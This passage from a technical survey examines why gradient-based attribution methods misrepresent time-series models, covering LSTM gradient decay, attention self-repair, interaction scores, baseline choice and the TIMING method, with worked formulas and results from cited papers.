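Their second measure does use the outline of the box. It adds up the differences between the saliency map and a perfect one, then divides by the number of cells in the box, so a blank map scores 1. The LSTM scored 1.003 for the middle box and 0.985 for the late one, against 0.891 and 0.903 with input-cell attention. Provided no cell's saliency exceeded 1, a score above 1 means that more of the total saliency fell outside the box than inside it. This fits a bias towards late steps, as does their saliency map for an early box, where the few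 bright cells are at the end. But the LSTM's maps were so faint that neither measure shows whether the cells in the middle box still ranked above most of the noise.

### Brain scans with an uninformative ending

The same paper has stronger evidence from real data. Ismail and colleagues used brain scans that the Human Connectome Project took while people performed tasks. They trained networks to distinguish a gambling task from a working-memory task using the activity of 360 brain regions. Each series had 38 time steps recorded during the task, followed by 10 recorded at rest. Networks trained on the resting period alone did no better than chance, which confirmed that it contained no useful information about the task.

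The resting period makes up 21% of each series, but it contained more than 70% of the cells that the LSTM's saliency map ranked in its top 10%. Removing those top-ranked cells lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. When Ismail and colleagues instead removed the top 10% of cells ranked by the saliency map of an LSTM with input-cell attention, the original LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%.

This comparison is informative because both cases use the same network. The LSTM relied on cells that its own saliency map had ranked too low. (Accuracy fell by 9.5% when the network with input-cell attention lost its own top cells, but that network is different and may be more fragile.) However, removing cells creates series unlike those in the training data, and gaps during the task might disrupt the network more than gaps during rest.

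The map may still have measured sensitivity accurately. Even an uninformative reading can disturb the memory if it arrives just before the output, whereas the effect of a small change in an early reading has time to fade.

### Changing the network instead of the method

Input-cell attention, which Ismail and colleagues proposed as a remedy, shortens the route from early readings to the output. (The "cell" in its name is the LSTM's processing unit.) A normal LSTM receives only the current readings at each step. With input-cell attention, it receives weighted averages of all readings so far:

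A(t) = softmax(W2 · tanh(W1 · X(t)ᵀ))

M(t) = A(t) · X(t)

X(t) is the grid of readings up to step t, and W1 and W2 are trained weights. Each row of A(t) holds one weight per time step, and these weights add up to 1. The LSTM then processes M(t) instead of the current readings. At the last step, M(T) contains every earlier reading directly, so the gradient can reach second 1 of a Twingo recording without passing through 299 updates.

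The attention has to operate throughout the series. When Ismail and colleagues applied it only to the last 10 steps, the saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still eventually vanished. Attention also adds computation, because step 300 weighs 300 sets of readings where a plain LSTM would process one.

The second remedy leaves the architecture alone and changes the training. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, calculate the gradient for every training example and replace the cells with the lowest gradients by random values. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

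loss = classification error + λ · KL(output for the original, output for the masked copy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns to give nearly the same output when its low-gradient cells contain nonsense. On an image dataset, each pass through the training data took 75 seconds, up from 24, and memory use doubled.

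On three planted-box datasets, this training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. It did not do so well on ten more varied synthetic datasets. There, Ismail and colleagues measured how precisely the scores picked out the informative cells, minus the same measure for a random ranking:

| Network | Plain gradient, normal training | Plain gradient, saliency-guided | Integrated gradients, normal training | Integrated gradients, saliency-guided |
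|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

The plain LSTM stayed below the random ranking with both kinds of training. Input-cell attention helped much more.

Saliency-guided training is also partly circular, because it uses the gradient to decide which cells the network should be able to do without. If an LSTM had latched an early fault trace, the trace would have a tiny gradient, so the training would scramble it and penalise the network for relying on it. The network might then learn to use the trace in a way that shows up in the gradient, or it might stop using it. The map would be faithful in both cases, but in the second the classifier would have lost a useful signal.

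Both remedies produce a new network whose gradients are easier to interpret. Neither can be used to explain the decisions of an LSTM already in service, because the attribution map would describe the new network.

### Shorter routes in convolutional networks and transformers

A temporal convolutional network with filters of width 3 needs eight layers to cover the 300 steps of a Twingo recording. The gradient passes through all eight layers whether the reading comes from second 1 or second 300, so the chain of factors is the same length for early and late readings. In the table above, the convolutional network is the only unmodified architecture that beats a random ranking with plain gradients.

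Plain gradients did worse than a random ranking on the transformer, even though self-attention connects every pair of time steps directly. One possible reason is that the softmax that turns attention scores into weights saturates when one weight is close to 1. *AtP* (2024), a paper on locating the components of a language model responsible for a behaviour, found that gradients missed many influential components for this reason. Most of them were keys and queries, the vectors from which a transformer calculates its attention scores. Recomputing the softmax without the component, instead of relying on the softmax's gradient, greatly reduced the misses.

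Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a second way attention can hide influence, which they call self-repair. In their example, a layer puts attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing the first position's score makes the softmax shift its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are suppressed.

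The gradient with respect to the attention score a(j) is

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) · Σ s(k) · (g(j) − g(k)), summed over all other positions k

where z is the model's output, s(k) is the attention weight of position k, and g(k) is the gradient for that weight. If all the positions with substantial weights have the same g, their differences are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the example, the gradient for each of the first two scores is only 0.01, although the output would fall by 0.98 if both positions lost their weight.

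Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they gave to several language models, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input. They did not test time series, but the conditions for self-repair seem likely to occur in them. Consecutive coolant readings are almost identical, so an attention layer that spreads its weight over ten of them would be averaging nearly equal values. Self-repair hides a reading's influence on how much attention its time step gets, but the reading also supplies the value that the layer passes on, and the gradient through that value remains.

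A near-zero gradient in such a case may or may not be an error, depending on which effect is being estimated. Edin and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner, but stopping both would have, so each soldier's individual effect is zero while their joint effect is not. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the individual effect is sometimes the right one to estimate.

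Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) estimates the joint effect. It changes only the backward pass, not the network itself, so it can explain a model already in use. GIM calculates the softmax's gradient at a temperature of 2, which flattens the attention weights. Positions with different values then get enough weight to keep the differences in the gradient formula from vanishing. GIM also treats the scaling factor in normalization layers as a constant and halves the gradient at products to prevent double counting.

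GIM outperformed gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in nearly all of the paper's tests on language models. Its correction for self-repair, a temperature change, seems to have contributed little to these results. On one question-answering dataset, removing this correction changed the main score by at most 0.06 across five models, and sometimes raised it. Removing the correction for products lowered the score by 0.24 to 0.50.

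Transformers can also have a position bias. *GRAIL* (2026), which uses gradients to decide which parts of a language model's reasoning to reward in training, found that saliency along the reasoning text was U-shaped, peaking in the first and last tenths regardless of their content. The paper links this to the fact that transformers are known to attend most to the beginning and end of a text. If so, the gradients may accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

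### Gradient peaks that move

A gradient can also pass through a long chain of updates without fading but end up in the wrong place. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead on a 2.5-kilometre grid. It produces longer forecasts autoregressively, by taking its own output as the next input. For 100 episodes of heavy rain in Paris, they calculated the gradient of the predicted rainfall with respect to the high-altitude wind at every point on the map.

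Essafouri and colleagues then added random noise to the wind and calculated the gradients again. For a one-hour forecast, the point with the largest gradient moved by up to about 32 kilometres. For a five-hour forecast, which runs the network five times, it moved by up to 115 kilometres. The forecast error changed by less than 1.5% in both cases. They conclude that each run of the network further displaces the gradients.

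Two proposed mechanisms could explain why the gradient shifts between positions. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so a little noise can redirect it to a neighbouring point. Attention can similarly switch from one group of positions to another. The tested network shrinks its grid with strided convolutions instead of max pooling, so attention is the more likely cause.

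The noise's standard deviation ranged from 10% to 100% of the range of the wind values, but the noise affected only one of the network's 21 input channels. If the forecast hardly changes when the wind field is very noisy, the network may not depend much on the details of that field, and the exact position of the gradient's peak may not matter much either.

SmoothGrad averages noisy maps point by point, so it blurs a peak that moves. Essafouri and colleagues' alternative, WassersteinGrad, averages the positions of the peaks as well as their heights, which made the maps considerably more stable. But when they removed the highest-scoring points to test faithfulness, the five-hour results were almost the same, at 0.762 for WassersteinGrad and 0.757 for SmoothGrad, with standard errors of about 0.017. They measured displacements in space and did not test whether peaks also move between neighbouring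 time steps.

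## Interactions between distant time steps

An attribution map holds only one number per cell, so it can't express an interaction, in which the effect of one cell depends on the value of at least one other. This would be true even if the gradient reached every early reading at full strength.

### A comparison of two readings

Suppose a classifier checks whether the throttle was open (1) or closed (0) at second 20 and again at second 280. It outputs 1 if the two readings differ and 0 if they match:

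f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

When the throttle is open both times, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 0. Changing either reading alone flips the output to 1, so the model uses both. But with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values give each reading a score of zero.

Integrated gradients assigns zero to x1. The gradient for x1 is 1 − 2·x2, which becomes 1 − 2α along the line from baseline to input, so it falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero. The Shapley value of x1 is also zero, because x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it is added second. The same holds for x2. DeepLIFT also gives both inputs zero if the implementation splits products evenly.

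Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, but the map is blank, just as it is for a drive with the throttle closed both times. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows the same result for a neural network that represents this function, XOR.

The zeros are misleading for someone who wants to know whether the model used second 20, because it did. They can still be defended, since the methods divide up the change in output from the baseline, and here the output does not change.

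The plain gradient does better in this case. It is −1 for both readings, which correctly indicates that lowering either would raise the output. Averaging over several baselines also helps. If the four possible pairs of readings are used equally often as baselines, each reading scores −0.25. But the additive model 1 − (x1 + x2)/2 gets the same scores, so a reader still couldn't tell from the map that the classifier compares the readings.

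Information also goes missing when the scores aren't zero. In the table below, the interaction is the output with both readings, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither (0 in every row):

| What the model does | Formula | Output with one reading | Output with both | Score of each reading | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
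| Adds them up | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs either one | x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Compares them | x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in every row. An engineer who sees two scores of 0.5 can't tell whether the classifier needed both fault traces to raise the alarm or whether either one would have been enough.

### Scores for pairs of time steps

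The obvious remedy is to score pairs as well as single cells. Janizek and colleagues do this with Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The score of reading i is itself a function of the whole input, so the method can work out how much reading j contributed to that score:

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − x'_i) · (x_j − x'_j) · ∫∫ αβ · H(i, j) dα dβ, with α and β each running from 0 to 1

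H(i, j) is the second derivative of the class score with respect to the two readings, taken at x' + αβ(x − x'). It measures how fast the gradient for one reading changes as the other reading changes. In the comparison it is −2 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so the pair's score is −0.5 in each order. Each reading's own score is its integrated gradient minus its interactions: 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The four scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, but each is nonzero, whereas the integrated gradients of both readings are zero.

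The Shapley interaction index starts from the interaction in the last column of the table and averages it over the sets T of other cells that might be present:

δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

index(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · δ(T)

With two readings, T can only be the empty set, so the pair's score is −2. The index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single readings. These already sum to the whole change in output, so adding the pair scores breaks completeness.

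*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores the property that the scores sum to the change in the model's output, by giving each reading only the effect it has on its own. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this index assigns interactions among three or more readings to the highest order it scores, which here is pairs. They instead extend the weighted regression behind KernelSHAP with a term for every pair.

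| Method | Score of each reading alone | Score of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | −1 (both orders together) | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The Shapley–Taylor scores are the easiest to interpret here because they show that each reading alone would add 1 and that having both takes 2 away. Integrated Hessians mixes individual effects with the joint effect. For the product x1·x2, neither reading has any effect alone, yet the method assigns each an individual score of 0.25 and the pair only 0.5. In the switch model, it assigns the late reading an individual score of 0.63, although that reading has no effect without the early one.

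Networks built from ReLUs cause a further difficulty because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU after training with SoftPlus, a smooth curve whose parameter b sets how closely it follows the ReLU's corner. The choice of b can greatly change the result. For example, a ReLU network could compare the two readings as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which has a corner where they are equal. After the replacement, the formula for Γ gives the pair a total of −b/4 at (1, 1). This total is −2.5 for b = 10 and −25 for b = 100, although the network's output differs by only about 0.12 between the two settings. The Shapley indices would still be about −2.

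The number of pairs is the main practical obstacle. A single-channel series of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the Twingo grid has about 2.9 million pairs. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled Shapley interaction index would need 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. Integrated Hessians scales better, because differentiating the gradient for one cell gives its interactions with all the others. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 sample points often sufficed. An analyst who already suspects second 20 could therefore get all its pair scores with fairly little computation, but a full table for 1,000 steps would take 1,000 times as much.

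Half a million pairwise scores are also hard to read. *GroupSegment-SHAP* notes that cell-level scores often spread an interaction across many cells. Cutting the series into 20 windows leaves only 190 pairs.

The evidence that pair scores find real interactions comes from data that is easier than sensor data. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on ten independent random inputs whose label was a sum of 20 pair interactions. Integrated Hessians picked out the largest interactions faster than three of the four rival methods. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth, the sampled Shapley index. They also compared two language models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer that classified it as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while a convolutional network that classified it as negative had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie bad". In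 sensor data, neighbouring readings are nearly interchangeable, so an interaction between two moments would probably be spread over many pairs.

### Patching a transformer one time step at a time

Activation patching tests for interactions inside a network without using gradients. The experimenter runs the network on a recording it classifies correctly and stores its internal values. The experimenter then runs the network on a recording it misclassifies, replaces some of the internal values with the stored ones, and measures how much the probability of the true class rises.

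*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a small transformer that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel. Each recording has 25 time steps and 12 channels, and the transformer classified 97.57% of the test recordings correctly. In the paper's main example, the transformer gave the true speaker a probability of only 0.107. Patching the entire output of one attention head in the first layer raised this to 0.787, a gain of 0.68. Patching the same head one time step at a time produced 25 separate gains that added up to only about 0.43.

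Kalnāre and colleagues attribute the gap to time steps reinforcing one another through attention, residual connections and normalization. A simpler explanation is the softmax. When the probability is near 0.1, a given rise in the raw score changes it less than it would near 0.5, so 25 small changes that each start from 0.107 look weaker when measured separately than when made together. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), largely remove this effect, though the correction is only approximate with nine classes. In log-odds, the published gains are about 3.9 for the separate steps and 3.4 for the whole head, so the shortfall disappears.

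In their second example, which uses a different speaker and a different head, the separate gains add up to about 0.10, against 0.19 for the whole head. The gap remains in log-odds, at roughly 0.6 against 1.0. Another result is also hard to attribute to the softmax. Kalnāre and colleagues ranked patches from all heads by their separate gains and applied them cumulatively. The first five raised the true speaker's probability to 0.54, but adding the sixth, which had helped on its own, lowered it to 0.48.

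This is weak evidence about distant time steps because it comes from only two pairs of recordings, both from one dataset with very short series. The patches also replace a head's output at a time step rather than the reading itself. Because of self-attention, the output at step 21 may already contain information from step 3.

### Correcting a gradient estimate

A large network has too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient, a shortcut called attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

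effect of the patch ≈ g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's values, g is the gradient and H is the table of all second derivatives. In the comparison of two throttle readings, changing both from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 0. The gradient is −1 for each reading, so the first term predicts a rise of 2. The second term is −2, which brings the estimated change to the correct value of 0. Integrated Hessians would give only −1 for the second term. Zhang and Wang explain that the method's weighting halves this term because the method is meant to divide credit, not to correct errors.

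The correction needs just one more backward pass, since software can calculate Hδ without building the whole table H. However, it gives only the combined effect of the interactions and doesn't identify which pairs were responsible.

Zhang and Wang tested it on language models, measuring the average error for the five most influential components as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right name, the error fell from 18.1% to 12.0%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.0%. With Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

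The single correction also fails under saturation. In the switch model, it predicts that removing the early reading would lower the output by 0.005, when the true drop is 0.9999, because the first and second derivatives are both tiny where the switch is flat. Using five steps gives an estimate of 0.90. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the size of the second term divided by that of the first, would flag the single-correction estimate, since the score is 5 here and their threshold is 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

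### Patterns that lie in no single cell

Some patterns involve so many time steps that even pair scores are the wrong tool. A single reading from a wave that oscillates once per second could just as well come from one that oscillates four times per second. Only the relation between readings reveals the frequency. A detector for a frequency ω might calculate the power of the signal at that frequency:

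power = Σ Σ x(t) · x(s) · cos(ω(t − s)), summed over all time steps t and s

Almost every pair of time steps interacts in this formula. If the input is a pure wave of 1,000 steps at exactly this frequency, integrated gradients with a zero baseline produces regular stripes at the peaks and troughs, and no time step gets more than 0.2% of the total. These scores are correct, but an engineer would hardly learn from them that the model measures a frequency.

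In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) built ten artificial classification tasks. In four, the class depended on a short pattern somewhere in the series. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of a wave, which they call latent features. They applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP to several classifiers and found that the attribution maps systematically failed to give relevant results for the tasks with latent features.

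Poor classifier accuracy doesn't explain this on the frequency tasks, where it ranged from 91% to 97%. On the phase tasks, the plain LSTM reached only 52%, so it had learned nothing for its maps to show. If the analyst knows which latent features matter, *What about the Latent Space?* recommends calculating them first and training the classifier on them.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, leave the classifier as it is and change what receives the scores. They choose a reversible transform T that turns the series into components z, such as frequencies, and treat the inverse transform followed by the classifier as a single model. For real-valued components, the score is the usual integral:

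score(k) = (z(k) − z'(k)) · ∫ ∂f(T⁻¹(z)) / ∂z(k) dα

They also extend the formula to complex numbers, which the Fourier transform produces, and prove that completeness still holds.

The method was tested on a small, hand-built convolutional network that separates waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz, using one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above. When applied to time steps, integrated gradients highlighted points at regular intervals, which explained little. When applied to frequencies, it assigned all the credit to the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other, which matches how the network works.

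They then explained the predictions of a trained network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one recording, where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the scores were highest at the heart's frequency and its double. In another, where the error was 26.78, they were highest at frequencies unrelated to the heart. This helps diagnose the model by showing whether it follows the pulse or the wearer's movements.

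Kechris and colleagues also deleted the top 3% of features from each recording. Deleting frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting time steps changed it by 10. The comparison favours frequencies because removing a frequency alters the entire recording, whereas removing a time step alters a single point.

Assigning scores to frequencies instead of time steps does not fix vanishing gradients. The Fourier transform is linear, so the straight line from baseline to input still passes through the same series, and the network has the same gradients along it. A frequency's score is the sum, over all time steps, of the average gradient times that frequency's part of the signal. If an LSTM's gradients have vanished for the first 200 seconds, a vibration that occurred only then will also score close to zero in the frequency map.

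A frequency score also does not show when the vibration occurred. Time-frequency transforms keep some of this timing information by calculating the frequencies separately for short windows. Kechris and colleagues support these transforms, as does *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, 2024), which masks parts of the transformed signal and needs no gradients. The analyst still has to choose the transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

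## Autocorrelation, baselines and inputs the model has never seen

Contributions need a baseline whether an analyst scores time steps or frequencies. Choosing one is hard for time series because they are autocorrelated, meaning that each reading depends statistically on earlier ones. Coolant temperature, for example, climbs over minutes rather than jumping. The baseline can break such a pattern, and so can the inputs between it and the recording. An input that breaks the pattern is off-distribution, unlike anything in the training data, and the network may behave arbitrarily on it.

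### What common baselines stand for

The same baseline means different things for different instruments, such as a pressure sensor, an electrocardiogram (ECG) of the heart or an electroencephalogram (EEG) of the brain:

| Baseline | Pressure sensor on a wing | ECG | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Still air, in unshifted data | A flat line, which no living heart produces | A flat line, as from a disconnected electrode |
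| Each channel's mean | Steady flow without vibration | A flat line at the average voltage | Almost the same as zero, since filtering removes the average |
| Random noise | Jitter without a physical cause | Interference without heartbeats | Normal signal strength without brain rhythms |
| A real recording | For example, an undamaged wing | For example, a heart at rest | For example, another person's brain |

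Franz, Duthé and colleagues compared three baselines on real sensor data in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026). They mounted a wing section on a flexible beam in a wind tunnel, sawed into the beam in stages, and used convolutional networks to recognise the beam's condition from the air pressure. Each sample has 150 time steps from 37 sensors and belongs to one of six classes. They used one network for a wing angle of 0° and another for 8°.

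Any reading is the sum of its channel's mean and a fluctuation around that mean. Integrated gradients can only give credit for what the baseline lacks. Franz and colleagues also ran the networks on the baselines themselves:

| Baseline | What it lacks | Accuracy on the baseline, 0° | Accuracy on the baseline, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Means and fluctuations | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Fluctuations only | Means | 16.7% | 16.7% |
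| Means only | Fluctuations | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The highest scores for the 0° network fell on a few neighbouring sensors at the wing's leading edge with the first two baselines. With the third, the scores were much smaller and fell on isolated time steps. Franz and colleagues say the baseline caused this scatter, because a real vibration should appear over several consecutive steps.

The accuracies help explain the small scores. With the third baseline, the networks still recognised the beam's condition in at least half of the samples, whereas guessing among six classes gives 16.7%, so this baseline is far from "no signal". The outputs for input and baseline therefore often differed little, and because completeness makes the scores sum to that difference, their total had to be small. An analyst can check any baseline this way with one forward pass.

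Franz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on pressure levels across the sensors and less on changes over time. The 16.7% for fluctuations alone is weak evidence for this, since neither network had been trained on recordings without their means. They therefore trained new networks on each part separately. The means alone gave accuracies of 86.5% and 83.7%, and the fluctuations alone gave 47.4% and 34.8%. These results are consistent with their conclusion, but they measure the information in each part of the data, not what the original networks used.

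### Hearts at rest and noisy brains

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) rejects the zero baseline because it matches no physiological condition. Cardiologists compare an ECG with one taken at rest, so the paper uses an ECG recorded while the person is sitting as the baseline. The baseline and the ECG being explained may start at different points of the heartbeat, which would line up a spike in one with a flat stretch in the other. To avoid this, the method shifts the baseline by up to one heartbeat and keeps the shift with the largest inner product, the sum of the products of matching readings.

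Getnet and colleagues applied this to a network that recognises seven activities, from sitting to running, with 98.5% accuracy. The scores were highest around the small waves before and after each beat's tall spike (the P and T waves) and low at the spike itself. They find this pattern plausible because exercise changes the spike least.

The alignment could produce the same pattern, though. Tall spikes dominate the inner product, so the best shift puts spike over spike. The input and baseline then differ little at the spike, and integrated gradients will tend to score it low even if the network depends on it. This explanation works less well for running, because a fast heartbeat cannot match a resting one beat for beat. Getnet and colleagues do not report a comparison with a zero baseline, which would help to test the explanation.

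*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* tested integrated gradients on EEGs with a zero baseline and with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. (Its results section instead describes the second baseline as specific to each subject.) The ranking of the 19 channels was much the same with both. This doesn't show whether the baseline affects which time steps get high scores, because the study averaged the absolute scores over all 400 time steps before ranking the channels. A preliminary look at the scores over time had found no stable pattern across subjects.

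Independent noise is also a poor imitation of an EEG. At 200 samples per second, the noise's power spreads evenly up to 100 Hz, but the study had filtered its recordings to between 0.1 and 40 Hz. About 60% of the noise's power would therefore lie at frequencies that were almost absent from the training data.

Using real recordings as baselines avoids that problem. The same study ran DeepSHAP with 40 randomly chosen training segments as baselines, and the resulting channel ranking agreed only modestly with those of the other methods (rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.44). The cause is unclear because both the method and the baseline differed.

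The choice of baseline alone can make a large difference. Kim and colleagues tested integrated gradients on 500 images, using a faithfulness measure on which higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The nearest equivalent of a blurred copy for a time series is a moving average.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses no baseline input. It changes the actual input step by step towards a point where the classifier gives every class the same probability, which it treats as "no signal", and adds up the gradients along the way. Martino and Tschiatschek tested the method only on images, where extra terms keep neighbouring pixels similar. A version for sensor data would need similar terms for neighbouring time steps, and even then an input that gives equal class probabilities might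 not resemble a real recording.

### A path that shrinks the whole recording

Even with a sensible baseline, the inputs along the path may not be sensible. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scales all readings by the same factor, so the ratios between time steps never change. Jang and colleagues object that the method therefore measures only how the output responds while the temporal pattern stays intact. In the switch model, for example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does not pass through (0, 1), the input that would show that the late reading is useless without the early one.

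Their second objection is that the shrunken recordings may be off-distribution. Suppose the Twingo's engine idles at 800 revolutions per minute. In unshifted data, at α = 0.25, the network receives an engine speed of 200, at which a real engine would have stalled. The gradients at that point count as much as those near the actual recording.

Other baselines also produce unrealistic inputs along the path. If the baseline is a second ECG whose heartbeats don't line up with the first, the input halfway between them contains both sets of heartbeats at half height. Higgs and colleagues warn that a path can cross physically meaningless regions even when both ends are realistic. For forecasting models, they suggest baselines with a clear meaning, such as the average weather for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another member of the same forecast ensemble.

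The scores could still be right despite both objections, and plain integrated gradients did well in Jang and colleagues' own tests. But the objections identify questions about the model that we can't answer by integrating gradients along the straight path.

### TIMING step by step

TIMING (Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients), the method that Jang and colleagues propose, keeps random stretches of the recording at their true values while it scales the rest from zero. Their main example is a set of hospital records with 48 hourly readings on 32 channels. The procedure is:

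1. Choose a position α on the path and multiply the whole recording by α.
2. Pick 50 random segments, each within one channel and 10 to 48 hours long, and restore the true readings there.
3. Calculate the gradient of the class probability at this mixed recording, and discard it for the restored cells.
4. Move to the next α and draw new segments.
5. For each cell, average the gradients from the path points at which the cell was not restored, and multiply the average by the cell's reading.

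In symbols, a mask M has a 1 for every scaled cell and a 0 for every restored one. The network receives

z = α · (M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. A cell's score is its reading times the average gradient at z over those draws in which its own mask value is 1.

Drawing one mask per path point takes much less computation than doing a full run of integrated gradients for each of many fixed masks. Jang and colleagues prove that, if the gradients are bounded, averaging over masks at each path point gives the same expected result as averaging the full runs. A single random mask per point only estimates that average, so the scores contain some noise.

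The masks let TIMING detect relations that the straight path misses. Suppose that the other reading has an even chance of being restored or scaled whenever a reading is scored. The early reading of the switch model then gets the average of two values: its ordinary integrated gradient, and the full drop in output when x1 alone goes to zero. The same calculation works for the classifier that compares two throttle readings:

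| Model, at (1, 1) | Change in output from (0, 0) | Integrated gradients (x1, x2) | TIMING (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, steepness 5 | 1.000 | 0.139, 0.861 | 0.569, 0.931 |
| Switch, steepness 50 | 1.000 | 0.014, 0.986 | 0.507, 0.993 |
| Comparison of two readings | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Under TIMING, the early reading keeps a high score however sharp the switch is, and the comparison no longer produces a blank map. However, the scores add up to 1.5 for the switch and −1 for the comparison. These totals show that TIMING lacks completeness, as Jang and colleagues prove, so users can no longer use the total as a check.

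According to the paper's proofs, TIMING still satisfies two other axioms. It satisfies sensitivity because, when the input and baseline differ in a single cell, the masks change nothing and TIMING reduces to integrated gradients. It is also implementation-invariant, like integrated gradients. The dummy property follows from the formula too, since a cell that the network ignores has a gradient of zero under every mask.

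The even chance in the table is too high for the longest dependencies, because long segments nearly always cover the middle of a recording but seldom reach its ends. With the settings above and uniform random draws, TIMING restores a reading from the middle hours at about 73% of the path points, but restores one from the first or last hour at only about 16%. If the early reading of a switch with steepness 50 came from the first hour and the late one from the last hour of another channel, the early reading would score about 0.17 instead of 0.51. A score of 0.17 is still about twelve times what the early reading gets under integrated gradients.

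Jang and colleagues also expect TIMING to reduce the off-distribution problem, because a partly restored recording is closer to the original than a fully shrunken one. It is closer in distance, but it jumps suddenly where restored and scaled readings meet. For example, a coolant temperature of 90 degrees might drop to 45 within a second and return half a minute later. The two objections conflict here, because testing how the network responds to a broken temporal pattern requires giving it a recording in which the pattern is broken.

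### Two models that agree on all real data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, uses three small forecasting models to argue against unrealistic inputs. Each predicts the next reading of a series from the last two, x1 and x2. All three are linear formulas, so it is clear which readings each one uses.

In the first scenario, x2 equals δ·x1 plus random noise, so the series is autocorrelated. The two models are

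f1 = β·x2

f2 = β·x2 + γ·x1

Only f2 uses x1 directly. In f1, x1 matters only because it influences x2, which the preprint calls a mediated effect. By the preprint's standard, x1 should therefore score zero under f1 and above zero under f2.

The second scenario removes the noise, so that x2 always equals δ·x1. The preprint compares f1 with

f3 = β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1)

The bracket is zero on every real series, so f3 and f1 always make the same forecast. The preprint concludes that x1 should score zero under both. The published scores for x1, averaged over many series, are:

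| Method | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the preprint wants | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
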